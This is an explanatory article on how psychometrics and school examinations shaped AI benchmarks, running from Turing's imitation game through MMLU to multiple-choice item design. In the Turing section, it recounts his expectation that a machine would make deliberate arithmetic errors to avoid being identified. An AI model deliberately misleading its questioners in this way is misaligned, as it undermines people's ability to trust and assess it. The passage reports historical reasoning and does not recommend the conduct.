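# How Educational Testing Shaped AI Benchmarks and Their Blind Spots

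## What an examination measures and what an AI benchmark is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many of the best-known benchmarks look like school or professional examinations. They consist of questions with known answers. A program marks the responses, and developers publish the percentage correct, often beside a human score. Proposals to judge machines by questioning them go back at least to Alan Turing's 1950 paper. By then, educators and psychologists had spent a century working out how to examine people. They had developed psychometrics, the study of measuring abilities and traits through tests, which includes a statistical theory of what a score means and how far to trust it.

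### From one question to a conclusion about a child

A spelling test from 1920 has all the parts of an examination on a small scale. Wilson and Hoke's *How to Measure* (1920), a handbook for American teachers, explained how to use a list of 1,000 common words that the researcher Leonard Ayres had arranged by difficulty. The teacher picks 20 words and reads them aloud one at a time, and the children write them in a column. For example, a third grader, about eight years old, might be asked to spell one of those words.

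Each word on a child's spelling test is an item, which is one question or task together with its scoring rule. The answer key lists the responses that earn a mark, and here it has only the correct spelling of each word. The child gets one mark for a spelling that matches the key and zero for one that does not.

Suppose the child spells 17 of the 20 words correctly. The raw score is 17, or 85 percent. The teacher can learn little from that score alone, because the child would have scored higher on 20 easier words. Ayres had dealt with this problem by testing the words beforehand. Schools in 84 cities gave them to 70,000 children in lists of 20, and he used the resulting 1.4 million spellings to sort the words into 26 columns by difficulty. "Me" and "do" went into column A because 99 percent of second-graders could spell them. "Judgment" and "recommend" went into column Z because even eighth-graders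 spelled them correctly only half the time.

The child's words came from column L, on which third-graders averaged 73 percent and fourth-graders 88 percent. Figures like these are norms. They describe the distribution of scores in a reference group, so that a tester can compare one person's score with the group's. The teacher can now conclude that the child spells better than the typical third-grader and nearly as well as the typical fourth-grader.

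The child might have scored lower on another 20 words from column L. Reliability is the consistency of a result across repeated sittings or equivalent questions. To make the result more reliable, Wilson and Hoke asked for at least 20 words per child and said 40 would be better. As a rough calculation, if the child has an 85 percent chance of spelling any word of this difficulty, and the words are independent of one another, luck alone gives the percentage score a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20), or about 8 points. With 40 words, it drops to a little under 6. The 3-point gap between this child and the fourth-grade average is therefore almost meaningless. The 12-point lead over the third-grade average is better evidence, but one list of 20 words is not conclusive.

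Psychometricians write the same idea as the equation X = T + E, where X is the observed score, T is the true score and E is random error. The *Assessment Glossary* of the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines the true score as the average a person would earn over an unlimited number of strictly parallel forms. Parallel forms are versions of a test that have different questions but are built to the same content and difficulty. Nobody can sit unlimited tests, so the true score can only be estimated.

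A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. The construct is the ability or trait the test's makers want to measure, in this case the spelling of ordinary English. Ayres chose the most frequent words in a sample of 368,000 words of real writing, mostly letters, newspapers and literary passages. Wilson and Hoke approved, because people need to spell only when they write. Such reasoning and evidence bear on validity, which NCME defines as the degree of support for a specific interpretation of scores in a given use. Validity is therefore a property of the interpretation, and one test can have strong support for one interpretation of its scores and none for another. The spelling score is good evidence that the child can spell common words from dictation. It is slightly weaker evidence about spelling inside whole sentences, where some studies had found lower scores, and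 hardly any evidence that the child writes well.

### How standardized tests took this form

Examinations are much older than the statistics used to analyse them. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, describe Chinese examinations for government posts more than 3,000 years ago and a British programme of 1833 for the Indian civil service that drew partly on the Chinese model. American schools mostly examined pupils aloud until the 1840s, when Massachusetts, under its education secretary Horace Mann, switched to written papers. These were easier to give to growing numbers of pupils, and every school received the same questions.

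Mann's allies also wanted evidence to use against the Boston headmasters. *Lessons From the Past* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) describes a long quarrel between Mann and the headmasters, in which the new examinations served to show how badly the schools were doing. Pupils gave 17,216 correct answers out of a possible 57,873, or 30 percent. The comparison between schools was less reliable than it looked, since schoolmasters usually chose which pupils sat the test. "Standardized" at this date meant only that the test came with published directions, consistent marking and instructions for interpreting the results, and norms were added later.

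In France, the education ministry wanted to identify children who were struggling with the curriculum, but doctors used labels such as "retarded" in different ways. The psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon gave a wide variety of tasks to children whom teachers or doctors had either unequivocally diagnosed as deficient or judged normal, to find some that separated the two groups. They realized that a child's performance made sense only in relation to age. Their graded scale of 1905 gave schools a common procedure to replace each doctor's impression. Binet objected to reducing a mind to a single number, but many of the Americans who adopted the method did not.

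People still had to mark written answers, and they disagreed. According to Davidson's *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, the Kansas educator Frederick Kelly complained in a 1914 dissertation that teachers' marks were subjective and took too much time. His remedy was a test whose questions left nothing to interpret. One item named four animals, cow, tiger, rat and wolf, and told the child to draw a line around each one that is useful on the farm. A child who drew a line under "cow" instead of around it earned nothing, despite presumably understanding the question. The state printing plant in Topeka issued the test as *The Kansas silent reading test* (1915). It is less clear whether Kelly invented multiple choice. *Lessons From the Past* credits him with the first educational test in that format, but elsewhere credits the format to the psychologist Arthur Otis.

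Otis worked on the tests that made the multiple-choice format famous. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the Army had to assign recruits to jobs quickly, but most intelligence tests of the time required an examiner to test one person at a time. A team of psychologists wrote a group test in under a month. Just under two million men took either the Alpha version or the Beta version, which was for recruits who could not read. Clerks could mark the multiple-choice answers by laying a stencil over the sheet.

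There was some evidence that the Army tests were useful for sorting soldiers. Alpha scores correlated with officers' ratings of their soldiers at a little over 0.6, and Beta scores at 0.5 or more, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, the ratings themselves were of doubtful quality, and the Army dropped the programme in peacetime. Several theorists then treated the same scores as a ranking of the inborn intelligence of races and nations, and their claims entered the debate over restricting immigration. The journalist Walter Lippmann protested that the Army had wanted an aid to classification and had not set out to measure intelligence. His objection was about validity, since evidence that a score is valid for one use does not show that it is valid for another.

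Schools and colleges took up the methods quickly. In 1926 the College Board, an association that ran entrance examinations for American colleges, introduced the Scholastic Aptitude Test, or SAT, and reported results on a scale from 200 to 800 with 500 as the average. The score alone showed candidates roughly where they stood among the others. Machine processing, which testers first used in 1935, cut the price of one vocational-interest test from five dollars to fifty cents.

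The remaining difficulty was organisational, since a national testing programme needs new questions, secure papers and comparable scores every year. In 1947 the College Board, the American Council on Education and the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching pooled much of their testing work in a new non-profit body, the Educational Testing Service, which had a permanent specialist staff. During the 1950s engineers at the University of Iowa built an optical scanner that read answer sheets in bulk. By one estimate Americans took 100 million commercially published tests in 1961, just under three for every enrolled pupil.

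### Benchmarks and language models

An AI benchmark has recognisable counterparts to most of this equipment. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, describe the traditional procedure: researchers assemble a dataset for a particular task, people help to label the correct answers, the researchers run a model on the data, and a metric chosen in advance summarises its performance. The entries in the dataset are the items, the labels are the answer key, and the metric is often the percentage correct. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, is a familiar example. (Schools use the word differently. There, a benchmark assessment is a progress check at a set point in a course.)

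The test-taker is usually a language model, an AI system that developers train to predict text and that can answer questions put to it in words. It operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one:

P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ)

Here xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, f is the function the neural network computes, and θ is the network's parameters, typically billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, articles and websites. They then train it further to follow instructions, using human-annotated examples or human feedback on its outputs.

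To put Kelly's farm question to such a model, an evaluator writes a prompt, the input text, containing the instruction, the four animals lettered A to D, and a request to reply with one letter. The model computes probabilities for the next token. The software either selects the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how varied the draws are. It adds the token to the text and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. With random draws, the same model can answer the same question differently on two runs. If the evaluator also asks for step-by-step reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before the letter, which can raise scores on reasoning tasks. A second program then extracts the letter and compares it with the key.

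### What examiners could take for granted

Test makers wrote a great deal about questions and marking but needed to say much less about candidates, because almost all of them shared the same few properties.

One assumption behind a test score is that the candidate had not seen the questions. Ayres warned that as children practised the words on his list, the scale would become "untrustworthy as a measuring instrument", since a high score would then show only that they had learned the list. For language models, the corresponding term is contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in the model's training data.

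Examiners also assumed that the name at the top of each paper identified one person, whose ability would be much the same on Friday as on Tuesday. The equation X = T + E depends on this assumption. Without a single speller whose skill is roughly constant, it isn't obvious whose ability an average over many sittings measures.

An examination score also depends on effort. *Studies of Elementary-School Reading Through Standardized Tests* (Gray, 1917) reproduces the instructions for a vocabulary test by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, which include "Do your best." Thorndike conceded that a low score might come partly from laziness or mischief. Beyond such requests, examiners relied on candidates wanting to do well, or at least to avoid the consequences of doing badly.

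A teacher who dictates 20 words assumes that the children can hear her, hold a pencil and follow directions. Thorndike's test began with a practice sheet so that the teacher could make sure each pupil understood the task. Because people share everyday abilities, examiners can test a sample of difficult tasks and assume that candidates can do the easy ones. A law examination doesn't test whether candidates can count the pages of a contract or remember what a client said ten minutes ago, because people who can answer the legal questions can nearly always do these things too.

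Finally, a candidate had to resemble the people used to calibrate the test. An 85 on column L is a good score for a third-grader because of how other American third-graders did on the same words. Psychometricians formalize part of this requirement as measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal ability from different groups must have the same distribution of item scores. An American court considered the broader question of suitable norms in *Hobson v. Hansen* (1967), a case on behalf of Black students in Washington, DC. The judge found that the school system could not properly sort them into ability tracks using a test standardized on a white, middle-class group.

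## How examinations came into AI research, 1950 to the present

AI researchers have taken questions from real examinations since the early 1960s. Many named the examination they used and explained why they chose it, so much of this history is on record. The practice of ranking systems on shared test data came instead from government-funded evaluations and machine-learning competitions that drew little from schools.

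### Turing's oral examination

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

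Turing made the comparison with examinations in his reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon who had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing pointed out that people already played the imitation game, without the second player, in the viva voce, an oral examination used to discover whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

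Turing imagined a machine defending a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and says Dickens's Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

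A written exam could include the question about spring but not the rest, because each later question depends on the answer before it. Follow-up questions let an examiner find out whether a candidate has a reason for a correct answer and can apply it to a new case. They also keep a candidate from relying on stored answers. Someone who obtains a 20-question exam in advance needs to memorize only 20 answers, but if an examiner picks each question from ten that suit the conversation so far, a five-question exam can go 100,000 different ways. Jefferson had dismissed machine-made signals of feeling as "an easy contrivance". Turing thought the phrase fitted a device that played a recording of a sonnet, but not a machine that could keep up this kind of conversation.

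Two candidates in a viva may face different questions, which means they have not taken the same test, and the result depends partly on the examiner. This drawback had helped push Massachusetts schools towards written papers in the 1840s.

Turing's game also has no answer key. One of his specimen questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the reply, after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. A schoolteacher would mark the answer wrong, but in the game a slip like this could help the machine. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. He proposed to count only how often interrogators identified the players correctly. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of doing so after five minutes of questioning.

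Later researchers mostly kept the idea of questioning a machine but dropped the conversation. Cohn writes in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter for the OECD, that Turing never meant the imitation game as a serious way to measure progress, and that the programs entered in contests based on it have arguably shown no important advances.

### Early programs and real test papers

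*A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961), an MIT doctoral thesis supervised by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, presented a program called SAINT. It did symbolic integration, the part of calculus that involves finding a formula whose rate of change is given by another formula. In the journal version, Slagle reported that SAINT had solved 52 of the 54 problems it attempted from MIT's final examinations for first-year students, in an average of two minutes each. He rated it roughly equal to a good first-year student.

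That is 96 percent, but it isn't equivalent to a student's mark in calculus, because SAINT attempted only integration problems and a student has to sit the whole paper. The examinations gave Slagle problems that someone else had written, at a level his readers would recognize.

Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, was more explicit about why he used test items. His program, ANALOGY, worked on puzzles that show figures A, B and C and ask which of five answer figures is to C as B is to A. He took one of them from the 1942 edition of the American Council on Education's psychological test for college freshmen. He chose the puzzles because a program would have to analyse drawings and reason by analogy to solve them, and because testers treated them as a "touchstone of intelligence".

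In one of his examples, figure A is a triangle with a small rectangle inside it and a dot above. In figure B the rectangle is to the left of the triangle and the dot is gone. ANALOGY first split each figure into objects and recorded how they were related, using terms such as "inside", "above" and "left". It then looked for objects in different figures that would match after a rotation, a reflection or a change of size. It used these results to build rules for turning A into B, here something like "remove the top object and put the inner object to the left of the outer one". Finally, it loosened each rule just enough that it also turned C into exactly one of the answer figures, and chose the strongest remaining rule.

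Evans wrote a description of every figure by hand, so ANALOGY never processed an actual drawing. One dot, for example, became a point with the coordinates 0.4 and 0.8. He argued that a fairly simple scanning program could have done this part. But a college freshman gets only a printed page and some instructions and has to make sense of both, which Evans had done for the program.

In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Allen Newell (1973), one of the founders of AI, complained that psychologists were studying dozens of small phenomena, such as how quickly people search a memorized list, without putting the results together. One of the three remedies he proposed was a single program that could take the instructions for many different experimental tasks and carry them all out. Alternatively, he suggested a program that could take a standard intelligence test, such as the Wechsler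 Adult Intelligence Scale or the Stanford-Binet, the American descendant of Binet and Simon's scale. He credited the psychologist B. F. Green with calling for such a program in 1964. Newell wanted a unified theory of the human mind, and an intelligence test was useful because it would force one program to do many things.

Few people took up the suggestion, but Selmer Bringsjord revived it as Psychometric AI. *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011) defines this as the attempt to build systems that perform at least solidly on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. Bringsjord required systems to do well on all of them in response to a 1987 objection by Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein that programmers would have to prepare a machine specially for each task in an IQ test. He agreed that this was true of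 programs like ANALOGY, which could do only one type of item. But he thought a broad test such as the Wechsler avoided the problem, because its examiner asks general-knowledge questions in ordinary conversation, such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic. He cited both Newell and Evans as forerunners, but conceded that the approach was not prominent in AI.

### Testing specialists compare programs with schoolchildren

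The earlier researchers came to tests from computing or the study of the mind. Around 1990, specialists in educational testing at the Center for the Study of Evaluation, part of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried to place AI programs on the same scale as schoolchildren. *Benchmarking Text Understanding Systems to Human Performance* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 1990) used "benchmarking" to mean comparing a program's performance with people's on the same task. An earlier UCLA study had compared a program that answered typed queries with children in kindergarten and first grade, aged about five to seven. The 1990 study took six programs that could read a short text and answer questions about it, and compared them with pupils in grades 6, 8 and 11.

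The team took one text from each program and combined them into a reading test with 48 questions. Thirteen adults supplied the first draft of the answer key. Each answer could earn up to two points. More than 300 pupils in southern California took the test. They also took a commercial reading test with national norms, so the team could convert their results into reading levels.

Together the six programs earned 81 of the 96 available points. The sixth-graders averaged 69, the eighth-graders 72 and the eleventh-graders, who were all in honours classes, just over 81. When the team considered the programs individually, four performed at or above the level of readers entering college. BORIS was at the low end of that level, and Kind Types was between the ninth and tenth grades.

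The results don't show that five of these programs could read like a college student, because the team deliberately used texts that the programs could already process. BORIS was built for melodramatic divorce stories, and another program, JULIP, could understand one text and answer three questions about it. A college-level reading score is useful to a teacher mostly because a pupil who earns it can also read other texts of similar difficulty. Some people in the pilot found the questions so simple that they suspected a trick.

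The UCLA researchers borrowed more from school testing than anyone before them in this history. They used national norms, trained scorers and a check on how closely the scorers agreed. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded their work while also paying for very different AI evaluations.

### Synonyms and analogies

In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) used a language examination to support a theory of how people learn so many words from so little information. Their method, latent semantic analysis, represents each word by a list of numbers based on the passages in which it occurs, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. They tested it on 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, or TOEFL, which colleges use to assess applicants. One question asks which word is closest in meaning to "levied" and offers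 "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated". The method chooses the option whose numbers are closest to those for "levied".

It answered 64.4 percent of the questions correctly. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 64.5 percent.

The questions came with human scores, and many other researchers adopted them. The Association for Computational Linguistics runs a page, *TOEFL Synonym Questions (State of the art)*, that lists algorithms with their scores and margins of error. By the same rough calculation as for the spelling test, a score of 64 percent on 80 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so a small difference between two algorithms could easily be due to chance. In *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy*, Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005) addressed this by generating thousands of similar questions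 from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. This made comparisons between algorithms more precise, but real applicants had never answered the new questions.

Peter Turney and his colleagues collected a somewhat larger set of 374 SAT analogy questions. According to *Learning Analogies and Semantic Relations*, 190 came from a book of actual SAT papers and most of the others from guidebooks and websites for students preparing for the test. In a typical question, the test-taker must choose the pair of words related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness". The answer is "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy".

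*Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis* reported that a program that estimated these relations from a large body of text scored about 56 percent, against about 57 percent for college-bound students. PairClass, a later program by Turney, scored 52.1 percent on the same questions, and *Analogy perception applied to seven tests of word comprehension* (2011) also applied it to six other tests. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 65.2 percent when the prompt included a few solved examples and 53.7 percent when it included none.

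The figure of 57 percent is an estimate that did not come from students who had sat these 374 questions. Turney and Michael Littman took the average for the whole verbal section of the SAT and assumed that the analogies were about as hard as the rest. They warned that analogies might be slightly harder, in which case 57 percent was a little too high. In 2020, GPT-3's developers gave the figure without this caveat, as the average score among college applicants. The College Board had by then stopped using analogies. *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations* records in a note its announcement that it would remove them from the SAT in 2005 to reflect changes in the curriculum, but AI researchers were still using them 15 years later.

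### School science and the case for exams

Word puzzles cover a small part of what schools teach. Project Halo, funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen through his company Vulcan, attempted to answer questions from a school science course. In *Project Halo*, Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004) described the project's eventual goal as a "Digital Aristotle" and noted that researchers were already overwhelmed by new results, even within a single discipline.

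The pilot gave three teams four months to build a system that could do well on the Advanced Placement chemistry examination, which American high-school students take hoping to earn college credit. One team's page, UT Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, opens with the advice that "every research field should periodically take a test". AI specialists turned 70 pages of the chemistry syllabus into statements that a program could reason with. According to *Project Halo Update*, the next system, AURA, let experts in physics, chemistry and biology enter the knowledge themselves.

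Peter Clark, who co-wrote the 2004 article, later led Aristo, a project at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that answered questions from the New York Regents science examinations, beginning with the fourth-grade paper for children of nine or ten. *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?* (Clark and Etzioni, 2016) used this work to argue that standardized tests should be a key part of any measure of AI progress. It presented exams as a better measure than Turing's game and placed its proposal in a line of work that included Psychometric AI, the TOEFL and SAT experiments, and Japan's Todai Robot Project, which aimed at the University of Tokyo's entrance examination.

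Some AI researchers wanted a test that was easy to score, available at several levels of difficulty, hard to pass with tricks, ambitious but realistic, and able to motivate other researchers. Exams already had most of these properties, and their scores were easy for anyone to understand and to compare with human results.

The range of difficulty was important to the argument because it let researchers make progress in steps. A program can look up which part of a plant produces seeds. Another fourth-grade question is whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be the best surface for a roller-skating race. Counting which words occur together is misleading here, since "sand" often appears near "surface" and "grass" near "race". It is more reliable to reason from the facts that people skate best on a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth. Between 45 and 65 percent of the questions, depending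 on the exam, also could not be answered without an accompanying diagram.

Clark and Etzioni also liked that exam questions had been written by other people for another purpose. A researcher who writes common-sense questions is likely to build in a personal idea of what common sense is. Artificial tests also tend to repeat one format, which encourages programs that can do nothing else. Clark and Etzioni gave the example of the Winograd schema, a pair of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. They insisted that programs take the exams exactly as written, so that researchers could not simplify the task. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had objected that exams leave out whatever people find obvious, and they replied that many questions require such knowledge indirectly.

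Their results were modest. On multiple-choice questions without diagrams, Aristo averaged 75 percent in fourth-grade science, 63 percent in eighth-grade and 41 percent in twelfth-grade. No system came close to passing a complete fourth-grade exam. The researchers wrote that even a pass would not necessarily show that a computer was intelligent, though it would demonstrate several skills people associate with intelligence.

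The claim that the harder questions could not be solved with statistics about words was based on the programs of the time. Clark and Etzioni allowed that existing data-driven methods might be enough, given more data and computing power, but said that this would be startling. That is roughly what happened, as later language models learned to answer such questions mainly by training on very large amounts of text. This result weakens the argument that a high score would require the kind of explicit world model Clark and Etzioni had in mind, but it does not undermine the practical case for exams.

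### Exams as training data

Exams also offered the large numbers of examples that neural networks needed. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collected 97,687 reading questions on 27,933 passages from the English examinations of Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Earlier exam-based datasets were too small to train a network on. For example, the Allen Institute's set of elementary science questions had 1,080 items.

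Teachers wrote the questions in RACE. Makers of other large datasets had mostly paid members of the public to write questions or generated them by computer. The answers in those datasets were often phrases that a program could copy from the passage. In a sample of RACE, 59 percent of the questions required some reasoning from one or more sentences, compared with 20.5 percent for SQuAD, a popular dataset based on Wikipedia. The best systems of 2017 scored 43 percent on RACE, and the researchers put the ceiling for people at 95 percent.

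The team had to change the exam papers to turn them into a dataset. They started with 519,878 questions from three free websites and discarded any with images or tables and any without exactly four options. They also removed questions containing the word "underlined", because the plain text had no underlining. One website stored its answers as pictures of letters, so they ran two character-recognition programs and kept the answers on which both agreed.

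Lai and colleagues set aside about 90 percent of the questions in RACE for training. A program could practise on 87,866 questions before taking a test of 4,934 more from the same source, which no pupil could do. They still argued that RACE was a relatively accurate indicator of machine comprehension, because experts had designed the questions to test human comprehension. But evidence about pupils who have read a few hundred practice passages doesn't automatically apply to a program that has processed 25,000.

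### From cloze exercises to BERT

A fill-in-the-blank exercise for people became a way to train language models. In 1953 Wilson Taylor published the cloze procedure in *Journalism Quarterly*. As Papernotes' *BERT* explains, Taylor used it to measure how readable a text was. The tester deletes words from a passage, for example every fifth one, and asks people to fill in the gaps. If they can restore most of the missing words, the passage is easy to read, so the score measures the passage more than the person.

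AI researchers later used the same idea to test programs. They removed a word or name from a news story or children's book and had the program supply it. A computer can produce such questions automatically, and one dataset built from CNN and *Daily Mail* stories contained 1.4 million of them. Lai and colleagues thought automatic production made the questions noisy, and pointed out that people scored only 82 percent on a set made from children's books.

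In 2018 researchers at Google made gap-filling the training task for a language model called BERT. A program hides some of the tokens in a passage at random, and the model predicts each one from the text on both sides of it. If M is the set of hidden positions, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce this quantity:

L(θ) = −Σ log P(xᵢ | visible text; θ), summed over every position i in M

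Suppose the sentence is "She handed the letter back to the ___" and the hidden word is "mailman". If the model gives "mailman" a probability of 0.9, this gap adds about 0.1 to the total. If the probability is only 0.01, the gap adds about 4.6. Training repeats this over a very large collection of text and changes the parameters slightly each time to make the hidden words more probable.

BERT's developers said Taylor's cloze task had inspired them, so this borrowing is documented. GPT-3's training task, predicting the next token, resembles a cloze exercise with the gap always at the end, but the resemblance alone does not show that one came from the other.

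### What went into MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) described how quickly models were catching up with humans on language benchmarks. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, appeared in 2018, and the best models beat the human score within a year. Models reached roughly human level on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as quickly. They had also been trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but no benchmark covered most of the specialized knowledge in those texts. The paper introduced a harder test, MMLU, to measure how much of that knowledge the models had learned.

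MMLU has 57 subjects and 15,908 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use in graduate admissions, or for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others were written for undergraduate courses or for readers of Oxford University Press books. Many subjects have a level in their name. "High School Psychology" has questions like those in the Advanced Placement course, and "Professional Psychology" uses practice questions for a licensing exam in psychology.

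| Group | Some of its subjects | GPT-3's score in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | Law, philosophy, history, moral scenarios | 40.8% |
| Social sciences | Economics, politics, geography, psychology | 50.4% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | Physics, chemistry, computer science, mathematics | 36.7% |
| Other | Medicine, accounting, marketing, global facts | 48.8% |

GPT-3 averaged 43.9 percent on the test, where guessing would give 25 percent. It scored highest on US foreign policy, at 69 percent, and lowest on college chemistry, at 26 percent. Smaller versions did no better than chance.

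The test's conditions were closer to those of a school examination than RACE's were. A model saw at most five solved examples in each subject before it had to answer, which Hendrycks and colleagues said made the test "more similar to how we evaluate humans". Each subject had at least 100 test questions, more than most exams for people. The comparison with human performance was less thorough, since it relied on online workers and on an estimate for experts that included some educated guesses.

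Hendrycks and colleagues also considered judging models on text the models generated, an idea they traced to Turing. They chose multiple-choice questions instead because these are simple to score, while generated text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

### Shared data and competitions

The questions in MMLU came from examinations, but the custom of comparing developers' results on the same data began elsewhere. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) starts its history of that custom in the early 1960s, with programs for reading handwriting. Each laboratory tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which worked best. At Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and converted the 1,800 characters to punched cards. One method with a published accuracy of 78.4 percent scored 19.6 percent on these characters.

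Other laboratories asked for the cards, and Highleyman offered to mail them to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He called them an "unintended, incomplete" and temporary standard. Woody Bledsoe then developed a program using the characters handwritten by 40 of the writers and tested it on those by the other ten. This was probably the first recorded case of splitting a dataset into training and test portions, which is now routine.

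DARPA made shared testing official. It had given AI laboratories millions of dollars in the 1960s with few conditions, and the disappointing results had damaged confidence in the field. When the agency resumed large-scale funding in 1986, its manager Charles Wayne introduced what became known as the common task framework for research on speech and written language. All the teams worked on the same precisely defined task. A neutral government body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, distributed the test data and scored the results with a metric chosen in advance. Funders could see whether a project was progressing without taking the researchers' word for it.

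Some researchers resented the loss of freedom. One account compares the experience to "being in first grade again", with constant instructions and tests. But the system was useful enough that some laboratories took part without DARPA money, and researchers began testing their programs as often as every hour.

The Netflix Prize of 2006 added a large cash reward and a public leaderboard. Netflix released 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system. It kept one set of test ratings private so that contestants could not tailor their programs to it. About 40,000 teams entered, and one of them reached the target in 2009. Netflix never put the winning system into service, because it combined 104 algorithms and the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

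Several parts of this tradition resemble a school examination. Private test data serve the same purpose as a secret exam paper, and the government institute acted rather like an examination board. But in Orr and Kang's account, the people involved were trying to make results comparable, satisfy funders or improve a product, and none of them took a method from educational testing. Even the "first grade" remark was a complaint about how the tests felt, not an explanation of their origin. The similarities probably arose because anyone who wants to compare many candidates fairly faces the same problems.

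The borrowing of questions is much better documented. Turney even took the word "stem", for the first pair of words in an analogy, from the literature on educational testing. Clark and Etzioni cited Turney, Lai and colleagues cited the Allen Institute's science questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues cited RACE. However, most of these researchers took questions, answer keys and sometimes an average human score, but not the methods that test makers use to calibrate questions and set norms. The UCLA group did use such methods, but the RACE paper does not include their study in its list of earlier exam-based work.

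The two traditions had met by October 2015, when the Allen Institute opened a contest in eighth-grade science on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. More than 700 teams took part, and by the end of January the best score had risen from 32.5 to 58.8 percent. Clark and Etzioni took this as evidence that exams could focus researchers' attention on a problem.

### Exam-style benchmarks in 2026

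By 2023, exam scores had become part of how companies launched models. OpenAI publicized GPT-4's results on professional exams that year. Google later reported its Gemini models' results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best score to date on 30 of them. Orr and Kang single out Google's claim to have outperformed human experts on MMLU for the first time. They argue that companies can turn such results into a marketing spectacle because machines and people can take the same tests.

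In 2026 developers still publish exam-style percentages for new models. MMLU is of little use for comparing the strongest models because they all score near the top. Developers have moved on to harder questions, and they also report tests in which a model works as an agent, for example by repairing software over many steps. Question sets with an answer key remain cheaper because a program can mark thousands of answers without a human examiner.

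## Multiple-choice questions

Multiple choice lets a program mark an exam without understanding the answers. The format assumes that people who pick the right option know the answer or can work it out. Education researchers were already disputing this assumption when AI researchers first used exam questions, and experiments on language models have since reopened the argument.

### Stems, answers and distractors

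A multiple-choice item has a question, which test writers call the stem, and a list of options. One option is correct, and the others are distractors, wrong answers that should appeal to someone who lacks the skill. Good distractors come from mistakes people make. Turing's sum, 34,957 plus 70,764, would work well with the options 104,611, 104,721, 105,621 and 105,721. The last is correct. A pupil who never carries gets 104,611, and one who forgets to carry into the thousands column gets 104,721. The answer Turing gave his machine, 105,621, comes from forgetting to carry into the hundreds column. If the distractors were 12, 500 and 900,000, a pupil could find the answer by estimating the sum.

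AI researchers can collect mistakes from models instead. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) used multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks, with wrong answers from 60 open-source models as the distractors.

Educators also have rules for writing items. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applied 19 such rules to 12 AI benchmarks, using a language model as the judge. The rules require exactly one right answer, plausible distractors and options that fit the stem grammatically. The judge found that every item it examined in HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with computer-generated options, broke at least two rules. Questions written by online workers or computers generally had more flaws than questions from real exams. Models scored lower on items with several writing errors, and removing flawed items changed the ranking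 of models more than chance would. However, the judge agreed with human reviewers on only 81 percent of decisions about benchmark items, while a judge that never found a flaw would have agreed on 74 percent.

Even a perfect item rewards some guessing. If a candidate knows a fraction p of the answers and guesses blindly among k options on the rest, the expected score is:

p + (1 − p)/k

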